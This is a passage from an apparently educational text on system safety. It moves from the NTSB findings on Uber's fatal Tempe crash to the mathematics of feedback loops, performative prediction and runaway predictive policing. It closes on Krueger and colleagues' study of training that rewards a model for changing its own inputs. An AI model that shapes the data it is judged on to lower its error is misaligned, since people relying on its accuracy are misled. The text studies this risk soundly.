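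| Machine with organisation and environment | The operator was watching a show. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one and rarely checked its video of them. It had no safety department or formal safety plan. Arizona did not review plans for testing. | Put two operators in each car. Sound an alarm when the driver looks away. Set up an independent safety department. Require state approval before testing. | Phone and video records, disciplinary records, company policies, interviews, state rules |

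Uber and the city of Tempe carried out every remedy in the table except state approval, which the NTSB recommended but Arizona had not introduced by late 2019. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails, and it increases as the machine becomes more reliable.

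### Does the widest boundary explain more, or only list more?

Someone could reasonably stop at the first row of the table, because better software would have been enough to save Herzberg. Uber reran the crash in a simulation with its software from September 2018, which combined changes from the first two rows. It recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

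But Uber's engineers wrote that version after they had learned what to look for. Unfinished software has other gaps that nobody has found, which the NTSB considers normal for a system under development. Safety then depends on whether another safeguard will prevent a death when the software gets something wrong. An analyst needs to include the organisation inside the boundary to see why there was almost no such safeguard in Tempe.

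The software paused because the operator was supposed to act. Volvo's braking was off because of the radar conflict. Uber had removed the second operator about five months earlier, after a new tablet made it easier to take notes on the car's behaviour. Using one operator per car allowed the company to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Each of Uber's decisions had a sensible reason, but each made safety depend more on one person's attention, and they combined much as the decisions about the Zeebrugge ferry had.

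Removing the second operator weakened Uber's feedback about its operators as well as its watch on the road. Uber relied on operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues, and it usually checked the video only after such a report. Once each operator drove alone, no colleague was in the car to notice phone use. In STAMP's terms, Uber's managers had a model of an operator with her eyes on the road and her hands hovering over the wheel, and they did not watch most of the recordings that could have corrected it. An analyst could not infer any of this by studying only the machine and the street.

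Other findings only add to the list of failings. The NTSB criticises Uber for patchy drug testing and for having no programme to manage fatigue, but it also found that neither drugs nor fatigue had affected the operator. It cites these lapses as evidence of a poor "safety culture", a term broad enough to cover almost any shortcoming in a company.

The findings can be sorted by whether a different decision would have changed the last six seconds. Leaving Volvo's braking on probably would have. Uber later installed an alarm that sounds when a driver looks away for several seconds. It would have had many chances to work, since the operator had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and once, earlier in the trip, for 26.5 seconds. The effect of a second operator is less certain. That person's main job had been to take notes on a laptop, although having a colleague in the next seat would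 have made it harder for the driver to watch television. A formal safety plan has a less direct link to those seconds, because its effect would have depended on what people did with it.

Gradual drift explains only part of the case. The move to one operator looks like a result of the cost pressure that Rasmussen describes. But Uber set up its self-driving division in 2015 and still had no safety department by the time of the crash. Much of the safety work missing in Tempe had never been done, so it could not have declined over time. A young AI company may have the same problem.

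### What could Uber have known beforehand?

Warnings can seem obvious after an accident. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". It is therefore worth checking which findings rest on facts that people knew before March 2018.

Uber could have known about several of these risks before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, although it rarely checked. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Psychologists had been publishing research on automation complacency for decades, and in 2017 the NTSB had named overreliance on automation as part of the cause of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. Uber's managers also knew that they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and that Volvo's automatic braking was switched off.

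The company also had the information it needed to find the software's most basic gap, which was that it could not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's goal. Its operators routinely met people crossing this way, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. The operators' trainers and the software's designers made different assumptions about pedestrians on the same streets, and a meeting between them might have revealed the gap.

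Uber's record of crashes would not have helped much. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States cover roughly 100 million miles for every death, so half a million miles without one is very weak evidence of safety. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car. A manager could have concluded from those figures that other drivers were the main danger.

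The organisational evidence showed that Uber was taking risks it could easily reduce, but an analyst in February 2018 could not have used it to estimate the probability of a death or to predict that someone would die within a few weeks. Other companies may have had similar weaknesses and hurt nobody, and the NTSB investigated only the company that had the crash.

### Dobbe's application to AI

Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and applies them to AI. He uses the Tempe crash to illustrate the lesson that an operator's error is a product of the operator's surroundings. Most journalists focused on the woman in the driver's seat, but Dobbe is more interested in what Uber could have designed differently.

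He cites three principles from Leveson for designing control that people and machines share. There should be more than one path to safety, so that a single error cannot block them all. The operator should have enough time and feedback to act in small steps. Errors should become visible while they are still reversible. Uber's car did badly on all three because its second braking system was off, its alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and nothing warned the operator that she had stopped watching the road.

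The same approach works for software that only sorts people into categories. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and some lost their homes. He finds faults in all four things that a controller needs: the system's goals included no safeguards, its actions were based on illegitimate inputs, and neither its observations nor its model covered what an accusation did to a family. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the families' finances and health in the process they modelled, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and for a proper way to appeal. He acknowledges that the software was part of a harsher policy, so better software would have solved only some of the problem.

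Organisations also need to find out when a system has become less safe in use. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, and notes that people avoid reporting when they expect no response or fear punishment. Uber created that fear by making phone use at the wheel grounds for dismissal while expecting its operators to report themselves.

### His criticism of the International AI Safety Report

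In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, a survey for governments of general-purpose AI and its risks. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects first to the report's definitions. The report defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, which leaves out the user and everyone else. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. If we applied these definitions to the Tempe crash, we would study the driving software and its alarm but not the operator or her managers.

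His second objection is that the experts confuse reliability with safety, for instance when they write about how reliably a method prevents a model from doing unsafe things. Facial recognition can be very reliable and still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for pilots are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements on the way and train for sudden changes.

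Dobbe also criticises the use of "unintended harm" to describe malfunctions that users did not expect. He argues that once developers know about a type of malfunction, they can foresee the harm and should be responsible for preventing it. Otherwise the blame falls on ordinary users, who are unable to spot the fault.

Dobbe is right about the definitions, which draw the boundary close to the machine. But the experts had said they would concentrate on technical methods, and they did discuss competition between companies and the information companies withhold from governments. They also named system safety as a useful approach. Dobbe credits them for this but regrets that it is missing from their executive summary.

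Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron goes further than his argument supports. If safety belongs to the whole system, an unreliable general-purpose model can be part of a safe one, as an unreliable weather forecast can. His more practical claim, that safety requirements have to come from the context of use, is more convincing, and Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point. For many safety-critical uses, he would prefer a simpler model built for the purpose, or no AI at all.

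## Why can feedback through the environment make behaviour hard to predict?

Analysts can correctly describe the machine, its surroundings and the people in charge, and still be wrong about how the whole system will behave, because the parts affect each other in loops and a loop can behave unlike any of its parts. Coupling, delay, nonlinearity and adaptation each cause this in a different way. Real loops often contain all four, but each calls for a different remedy, so it helps to consider them separately.

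### Coupling: two steady parts, one unsteady pair

Ashby observed that two parts can each be stable alone and unstable when joined. Two equations are enough to show this. Let x be the machine's deviation from its normal state and y the environment's, and let them change at these rates:

dx/dt = −x + a·y

dy/dt = −y + b·x

The terms −x and −y pull each deviation back towards zero. The number a measures how strongly the environment affects the machine, and b measures how strongly the machine affects the environment. If both are zero, every disturbance fades.

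If x stays at 1, the environment settles at y = b. If y then stays at b, the machine settles at x = a·b. One trip round the feedback loop has therefore turned a deviation of 1 into a·b. This factor, by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one trip, is called the loop gain.

With a = b = 0.5, the loop gain is 0.25, so a deviation shrinks to a quarter of its size after one trip and a sixteenth after two. With a = 2 and b = 0.6, the gain is 1.2, and the deviation roughly doubles after four trips. In the exact solution, when a and b are positive, the pair's deviation eventually changes in proportion to e^((√(ab) − 1)t), so it also fades if a·b is below 1 and grows without limit if a·b is above 1.

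Testing either part alone would not reveal this. Someone who measured only b = 0.6 would correctly conclude that the environment's response is weaker than the machine's push. The heater and the tenant with the open window form such a loop, and whether it runs away depends on both of them.

Exact values of a and b would be enough to predict everything the pair will do, but small errors in measuring them matter a great deal when the loop gain, a·b, is near 1. If the loop gain is below 1, a constant outside push of size p moves the machine by p/(1 − a·b). This is ten times the push at a loop gain of 0.9 and twenty times at 0.95, but at 1.05 the deviation never settles.

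### Delay: the right correction, too late

Suppose the manager of our heated building corrects a room's temperature every morning by removing a fraction k of the deviation. If the manager's reading is d days old, the deviation x on day n + 1 is:

x(n+1) = x(n) − k·x(n−d)

The room has been 1 degree too warm for several days, and the manager starts correcting it with k = 0.8:

| Day | Today's reading (d = 0) | Yesterday's reading (d = 1) | Reading from two days ago (d = 2) |
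|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 0.22 | −3.20 |

In the last column, the room is already 0.6 degrees too cold on day 2, but the manager acts on the reading from day 0 and cools the room by another 0.8 degrees. When the manager uses yesterday's reading, the room also overshoots, but the swings die away.

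The system is stable exactly when k lies between 0 and 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* credits this result to Levin and colleagues and to Kuruklis. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and 0.618 with a delay of two. A correction of 0.8 is therefore stable with a delay of one step but unstable with a delay of two, even though the manager follows the same rule.

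The same equation appears in the training of neural networks. Developers sometimes split a network across a chain of processors to use their hardware fully, and each correction to the network's weights is then based on weights that are several updates old. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, simulated a simple version of this, which diverged quickly with a step size of 0.2 and a delay of 10 updates. The formula limits the step size to about 0.15 at that delay, and allows 0.2 only up to a delay of 7. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit.

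To fix this, they took smaller steps where the delay was longer and added a second correction for weights that change partway through a calculation. With these changes, they trained two standard types of network about as well as methods that avoid the mismatch. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives an error bound in which the delay is always multiplied by the step size, so small enough steps make its effect negligible.

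A feedback delay is manageable if it is known. Engineers training a model can count the delay in updates, but a delay that runs through people's habits or a market may be unknown and may change. A trial that ends before the environment has responded doesn't test the feedback loop.

### Nonlinearity: nearly equal starts, different futures

In the two calculations so far, doubling the starting deviation doubles every later value, so a 1 per cent error in measuring that deviation produces a 1 per cent error in the forecast. This proportionality can fail in nonlinear loops.

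The standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population. Let x be the number of insects in a habitat as a share of the largest number it could hold. The next year's share is:

x(n+1) = r·x(n)·(1 − x(n))

The factor r·x stands for breeding, and (1 − x) stands for the shortage of food that the insects themselves create. At r = 4, two populations that differ by one part in ten thousand of the habitat's capacity develop like this:

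| Year | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

By year 14, one habitat is nearly empty and the other is full, even though nothing random has happened. The gap between their populations doubles every year on average, but the populations stay between 0 and 1, so the error eventually becomes as large as the range of possible populations. Counting the insects a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten years.

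Many nonlinear loops are predictable, including this one at lower values of r. At r = 2, nearly every starting population settles at half the habitat's capacity. An analyst therefore cannot infer this sensitivity to the starting point, known as chaos, from the presence of a nonlinear loop alone.

### Adaptation: when steady running hides the fault

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it works. Engineers use one when they don't know the process it controls well enough to fix the settings in advance. From the 1970s onwards, they found that such a controller could run steadily for a long time, suddenly break into violent oscillation and then settle again, a pattern they called bursting.

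We can simplify a worked example from *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) by choosing convenient numbers. Suppose the process is y(n+1) = y(n) + u(n), where y is the output, u is the control action and the target for y is 1. The controller sets u = −θ₁·y + θ₂ and learns θ₁ and θ₂ from experience. The best values are θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, which bring y to the target in one step from any starting value.

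But once y has reached 1, any pair of equal settings keeps it there, because the two terms cancel and u is zero. The steady output therefore gives no way to tell the right pair from a wrong one. The difference appears only when something disturbs the output, because the deviation is then multiplied by (1 − θ₁) at each step. The deviation changes sign at each step both at θ₁ = 1.9 and at θ₁ = 2.1, but it shrinks by 10 per cent each time at 1.9 and grows by 10 per cent at 2.1.

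Small disturbances can make the settings drift, because the controller keeps adding up tiny errors. If they drift from 1 past 2, the output looks perfect until the next disturbance sets off an oscillation. The oscillation gives the controller varied data again, so it learns better settings and the oscillation stops. The drift can then start again.

Engineers call sufficiently varied data "persistent excitation". Without it, a controller can do its job even though it has learned the wrong settings. According to the 2021 history, bursting can arise in any system that learns about a process while controlling it. A company that retrains a model on data the model has changed is also running an adaptive loop.

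*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites bursting as a warning for AI, arguing that designers could not have predicted it because it happens only when the controller is running the real plant. That is a fair description of the first designers' position, but researchers later explained the mechanism and reproduced the underlying drift in simulations. To reveal this drift, a test must let the controller keep learning, include disturbances and run for long enough.

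The remedies also have drawbacks. Engineers can feed in a varied signal, but this disturbs the process they are trying to keep steady. They can add a term that pulls the settings back towards zero, but this may bias the settings. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) proposes stopping the learning once vibration falls below a chosen threshold. That prevents the drift, but a controller with frozen settings can't adapt if the structure later changes.

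### Behaviour that only a simulation can find

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Even a being with unlimited knowledge would have to work through the steps to predict such a state, though it could do so faster than we can.

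His main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either living or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns never change. The glider, a pattern of five cells, moves diagonally across the grid for ever. The R pentomino, which also has five cells, grows irregularly and produces gliders. People had to run it to find out whether it would keep growing, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

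Chaos and weak emergence are different, although Bedau mentions chaos as one source of weak emergence. For the logistic map at r = 4, which is chaotic, the formula x(n) = sin²(2ⁿ·arcsin√x(0)) gives the value for any year without calculating the years in between. The formula doesn't make long forecasts any more accurate, because the factor 2ⁿ magnifies any error in the starting value. In the Game of Life, the starting pattern is known exactly, and the only obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation required.

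*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Jessica Wilson, another philosopher, that Bedau's definition concerns what we can know rather than what the world is like. Safety analysts can leave that dispute open, because they are concerned with what they can know. A more practical difficulty is that failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove there is none.

### Behaviour that no test revealed

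Tests may also all miss a behaviour because the machine changes the conditions under which people tested it. Suppose an installer tries out a new thermostat for a day, and it works well. Over the next month, the steady heat makes the room stuffy, and the tenant starts sleeping with the window open. The test was accurate for the room as it was that day, but the thermostat's own operation has since changed those conditions.

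The installer's model left out the tenant, so a faster computer would not have helped. A month-long trial or a simple model of how people respond to stuffy air might have helped. In Jackson's terms, the machine's own behaviour made an assumption about the environment false.

*Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI in supply chains and other business operations, where feedback often arrives "late, distorted, or endogenous" (produced by the system itself). An AI's decision can change the conditions for later decisions, so a decision that is sensible by itself can be bad for the whole operation.

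When a system surprises its designers, it is therefore worth checking whether their model included the feedback loop. If it did, they may need more simulation runs or better measurements, but rerunning a model that omits the loop will only repeat the mistake.

### Organisms that change what selects them

Biologists have the most developed theory of feedback through the environment. *An introduction to niche construction theory* defines niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own and each other's evolutionary niches. Animals build nests and burrows, and plants cast shade and alter the flow of nutrients. These changes can alter natural selection and so affect how the organisms evolve.

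The idea became prominent through Richard Lewontin, a Harvard biologist who objected to treating the environment as a fixed problem that organisms solve. In a simple version of that view, the organism O changes in response to its environment, while the environment E changes by itself. Lewontin replaced it with a pair of equations in which each depends on both:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The coupling example has this form, with f = −x + a·y and g = −y + b·x. Close to a balance point, most pairs of smooth functions behave much like a linear pair of that kind with different coefficients, so loop gain is useful well beyond this example. Further away, the shapes of f and g determine whether a growing deviation levels off, cycles or keeps growing.

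The loop can also slow change. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* gives the example of *Anolis* lizards, which move to warmer places when they are cold. This weakens selection for bodies that cope better with cold. A biologist who measured only air temperature would expect more evolutionary change than occurs.

Biologists disagree about how much the theory adds. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* points out that Darwin had already written about earthworms and corals altering their surroundings, and that some of the earliest mathematical models of selection included such feedback. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, defend George Williams's view that organisms adapt to their environments and never the reverse. They accept that each affects the other, but argue that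 selection pushes organisms towards greater fitness, while nothing comparable pushes an environment to suit its inhabitants.

Neither criticism undermines the equations, which require only that each side affects the other. The second does show a limit of the comparison with machines, because a machine's environment often includes people, who adapt on purpose. The tenant opens the window to get fresh air, and may find another way to get it if somebody locks the window.

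### Feedback is also what makes control possible

Feedback also lets a control system cope with conditions that nobody predicted. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it leaves the room cold whenever the night is colder than the installer expected. A thermostat responds to the room's temperature, so it can handle cold nights, draughts and a weak heater without a forecast of any of them.

The coupling equations support the objection. Suppose the environment's push opposes the machine's deviation, with a = −9 and b = 1. The formula p/(1 − a·b) gives p/10, so the loop cuts the effect of a constant push to a tenth. It also makes the deviation less sensitive to errors in the estimate of a. If a is 20 per cent weaker than estimated, the deviation rises only from 0.10 to 0.12 of the push, whereas an error of about 5 per cent doubled the deviation when the loop gain was 0.9. Opposing feedback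 can therefore make a system much easier to predict than its parts are.

In this pair of equations, with no delay, a loop that opposes deviations always settles, and a loop that reinforces them settles only if its gain is below 1. If the loop gain is between −1 and 1, the pair settles however long the delay is. Strong correction is accurate but needs fast feedback. At a gain of −9, the pair settles only if the total delay is less than about 0.24 time units, where one unit is the time a deviation left alone takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its original size.

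In 1966, the engineer George Zames proved the small-gain theorem, which also covers many nonlinear systems. Under this theorem, a loop of two stable parts is stable if the largest factors by which each part can amplify a signal multiply to less than 1. Engineers can therefore establish stability from these two limits, without knowing either part in detail. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the loop with a gain of −9 is stable without meeting it.

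Even in a stable loop, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies can amplify them at others. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, showed that it always does in a large class of linear loops. Compared with having no loop, the loop with a = −9 and b = 1 cuts the effect of a constant push to a tenth, but it multiplies the effect of a push that reverses about every 0.9 time units by 1.8.

A loop also has to respond to the right quantity. The thermostat under the lamp kept its reading close to 20 degrees while the room went cold, and no adjustment to its gain or delay would have helped the tenant. The presence of feedback therefore doesn't determine whether people can control a system, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that loops through the environment make control impossible.

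### Proving a limit without predicting the path

A safety engineer may need to know only that a system will stay within safe limits, not exactly what it will do. In the logistic map at r = 4, a realistic count is not precise enough to forecast the population thirty years ahead, but we can still prove that a population that starts between 0 and 1 will stay there. The expression 4x(1 − x) equals 1 − (2x − 1)², which lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does.

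The proof works because it considers a single step from every allowed state, whereas a forecast has to follow one state through every step and accumulates error along the way. Long-run averages can also be predictable. From almost any starting point, the population spends about a fifth of its years above 0.9, although nobody can say far in advance which years.

Adaptive control has comparable results. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* explains that engineers have proved, for certain controllers, that the output stays within some limit and approaches its target, even though the controller's settings may converge on wrong values. The basic theorem assumes that there are no disturbances and that the engineers know the process's delay and some facts about its structure. Later versions allow for disturbances, for example by confining the settings to a fixed range.

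Such a limit is useful only if it excludes dangerous values. A proof that an output stays finite does not rule out a burst large enough to break the equipment. In our building, the heater's size gives a more useful limit. If the heater can raise the room at most 25 degrees above the outdoor temperature, then on a freezing night no software error can heat the room above 25 degrees. An error could still leave the room too cold for the tenant, so that risk needs a separate safeguard.

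The proof also depends on the rule staying the same. If r rises by 2.5 per cent, from 4 to 4.1, a population at half capacity goes to 1.025 the next year, outside the guaranteed range, and the formula then produces negative numbers that grow without limit. When a machine can alter its surroundings, engineers therefore have to show that its actions can't change the rule enough to invalidate the proof.

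## What happens when an AI system changes the data it later learns from or reads?

A thermostat changes the temperature that its sensor measures next. An AI model can also change its future input, because people act on its predictions and share what it writes. The model may receive the changed data during training, which alters the model itself, or during a task, which alters only what the model does next.

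### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a prediction performative, because acting on it changes the outcome it forecasts. Economists had written about this effect since the 1920s, but machine-learning engineers usually treated the change as an outside disturbance and retrained their models to keep up.

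A small example shows when retraining catches up. A video site predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video, and it displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The video's own appeal is worth 10 minutes, and prominence adds ε minutes for every minute the site predicted:

average outcome = 10 + ε × last prediction

After each round, the site retrains its model, and the new prediction equals the average it has just observed.

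| Round | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Limit | 20 | None |

Here ε is the loop gain. At 0.5, each round halves the distance to 20. A prediction of 20 produces an outcome of 20, so retraining at that point changes nothing. At 1.2, each step is 1.2 times as large as the one before. On a real site, growth would stop when visitors ran out of time, but the formula has no such limit.

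Real models have many parameters, which Perdomo and colleagues write as θ. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use the model. The data have sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. When ε is small, similar models produce similar data.

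Retraining then turns a shift in the data into a shift in the model. The size of that second shift depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and let β limit how fast its slope changes when the data or the parameters change. One full round multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining settles on a single model if:

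ε < γ/β

For squared error, β equals γ and the threshold is 1, as in the video example. Above the threshold, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases where it never does.

In another of their examples, no model is stable at any setting. We can read it as a traffic forecast. If the forecast gives at least an even chance of a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they crowd onto it. Each time the model is retrained, it switches between predicting a jam with certainty and predicting a clear road, and it is wrong every time.

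### A stable model may not be the best one

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

For example, suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecast is 0.5 + θ. The stable model, with θ = 0.25, forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model, with θ = 0.33, forecasts an 83 per cent chance, but the coin lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast raises the chance of heads and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

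Neither property guarantees that people are better off. The bank's model could be both stable and accurate because its interest rates drive applicants into default, and someone who monitored only its accuracy would see nothing wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues tested the convergence result in a simulation that began with real credit records from 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. The applicants' reactions followed a formula, so we can't learn from the simulation how large ε is at a real bank.

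### When the model's influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers loops that are too strong for the 2020 condition. The remedy is a penalty on large predictions, which changes the update in our video example to:

new prediction = (10 + ε × last prediction) / (1 + δ)

With ε = 1.2 and a penalty of δ = 0.5, the predictions go from 10 to 14.7, 18.4 and 21.4, and approach 33.3. Any penalty above ε − 1 makes them settle. But when the site predicts 33.3 minutes, visitors watch for 50, so the final prediction is a third too low.

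Hardt accepts this but argues that the ranking stays correct even though the absolute numbers are distorted. If ε is the same for every video, one with twice the appeal gets twice the prediction, and a ranking may be all the site needs. The argument is weaker if some videos gain more from prominence than others. Under Hardt's formula for that case, without a penalty, a video with an appeal of 10 minutes and ε = 0.5 settles at 20, while one with an appeal of 8 and ε = 0.7 settles at 26.7, so the less appealing video ranks first.

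Hardt also gives a way to measure the feedback from three successive predictions, before it does much damage. In the example, the predictions are 10, 22 and 36.4. The steps between them are 12 and 14.4, and dividing the second step by the first gives 1.2. This works only if ε and the video's own appeal stay constant over those rounds, and real data would add noise.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that stable solutions exist for some common losses that the 2020 theorem excludes, if the developer deploys a mixture of models. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove that the more a model changes the world, the less its developers can learn from the data. In their worst case, an app's existing users behave as predicted, while the wider population does the opposite. They illustrate these limits on learning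 with real data on how people are assigned to job training.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence from language models. Researchers trained several models to predict a measure of how readily they themselves agree. The models got much better at this, but the training also changed how readily they agreed. The less a model's behaviour changed, the closer its predictions came to the target, so scoring a model trained this way against its old behaviour is misleading.

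### Police records that depend on patrols

The video site observes how long people watch every video, but police discover some crimes only where they patrol, which makes the loop worse. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn model, a standard model in probability theory.

The urn contains red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

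If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the early draws, when it should settle at half and half. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

If the rates differ, even slightly, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more crime. With rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52 per cent of them to B. In the urn, equal patrols produce records in the ratio 10 to 11, so patrols start to favour B. The next records reflect both the extra patrols and the higher crime rate, so the imbalance keeps growing.

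Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The neighbourhood with the most recorded crime should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols in one comparison and 61.0 per cent in another, but the simulation sent it 100 per cent in both.

Residents also report crimes regardless of where the police patrol, which weakens the feedback loop considerably. If reports match the true crime rates and carry half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols in the 10-and-11 example, compared with a correct share of 52.4 per cent. The extreme result therefore requires a system that learns only from what patrols find. The National Academies' workshop record, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), also notes that a system's output depends on whether it uses calls for service or arrests.

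To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding the records of some crimes that patrols discover. If police go to A on 90 per cent of days, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find there, and only 10 per cent of those they find in B. The remaining records are then proportional to the crime rates. This changes only the input to the prediction software. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that models crimes like earthquake aftershocks, the correction brought the average split of patrols close to the right one, although individual runs remained noisy.

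The correction assumes that patrols find crimes at the true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. Their urn model also leaves out deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues point out that patrols can prevent crime, which would reduce the number of crimes recorded in heavily patrolled areas and counteract the runaway loop.

### Is predictive policing worse than what it replaced?

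Before police used prediction software, they already sent patrols to places with many recent crimes. This practice, called hot-spot policing, has its own feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared it with predictive policing using crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days in eight settings, running each setting 20 times. The settings varied in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

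On average over the whole period, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. By the last day, however, a hot-spot method that used a year of records was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol is fairer and more accurate in the short term but amplifies bias faster, so it could do worse over a longer period. But on one measure of racial bias, a hot-spot method that used only the last month of records drifted fastest in five of the eight settings.

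Some of the simulated bias consisted of extra patrols in White neighbourhoods, which contradicts earlier simulations of other cities. A feedback loop amplifies any initial imbalance in the records and the method, so results from Oakland may not apply elsewhere.

There is much less evidence from police forces that used such systems. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined a field experiment in Los Angeles. Human analysts chose the patrol areas on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Semsar and colleagues object that this doesn't show where patrols would concentrate after long use. A loop that builds up slowly in the shared records could also affect both kinds of day, so comparing them might not reveal it.

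Journalists at The Markup studied PredPol's real predictions. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), they found that the software often predicted far more crime in neighbourhoods that were not mainly white, sometimes by orders of magnitude. This is evidence of a large disparity in a deployed system, but the disparity could have been in the crime records from the start. To show that there was a feedback loop, researchers would have to follow the predictions over time and separate the effect of patrols from that of crime.

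### Training that rewards a system for changing its inputs

In the coin example, a model could reduce its error by making the coin more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't find that solution, because each round fits the data already collected and doesn't account for how the new model will change the next batch. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked what kind of training would find it.

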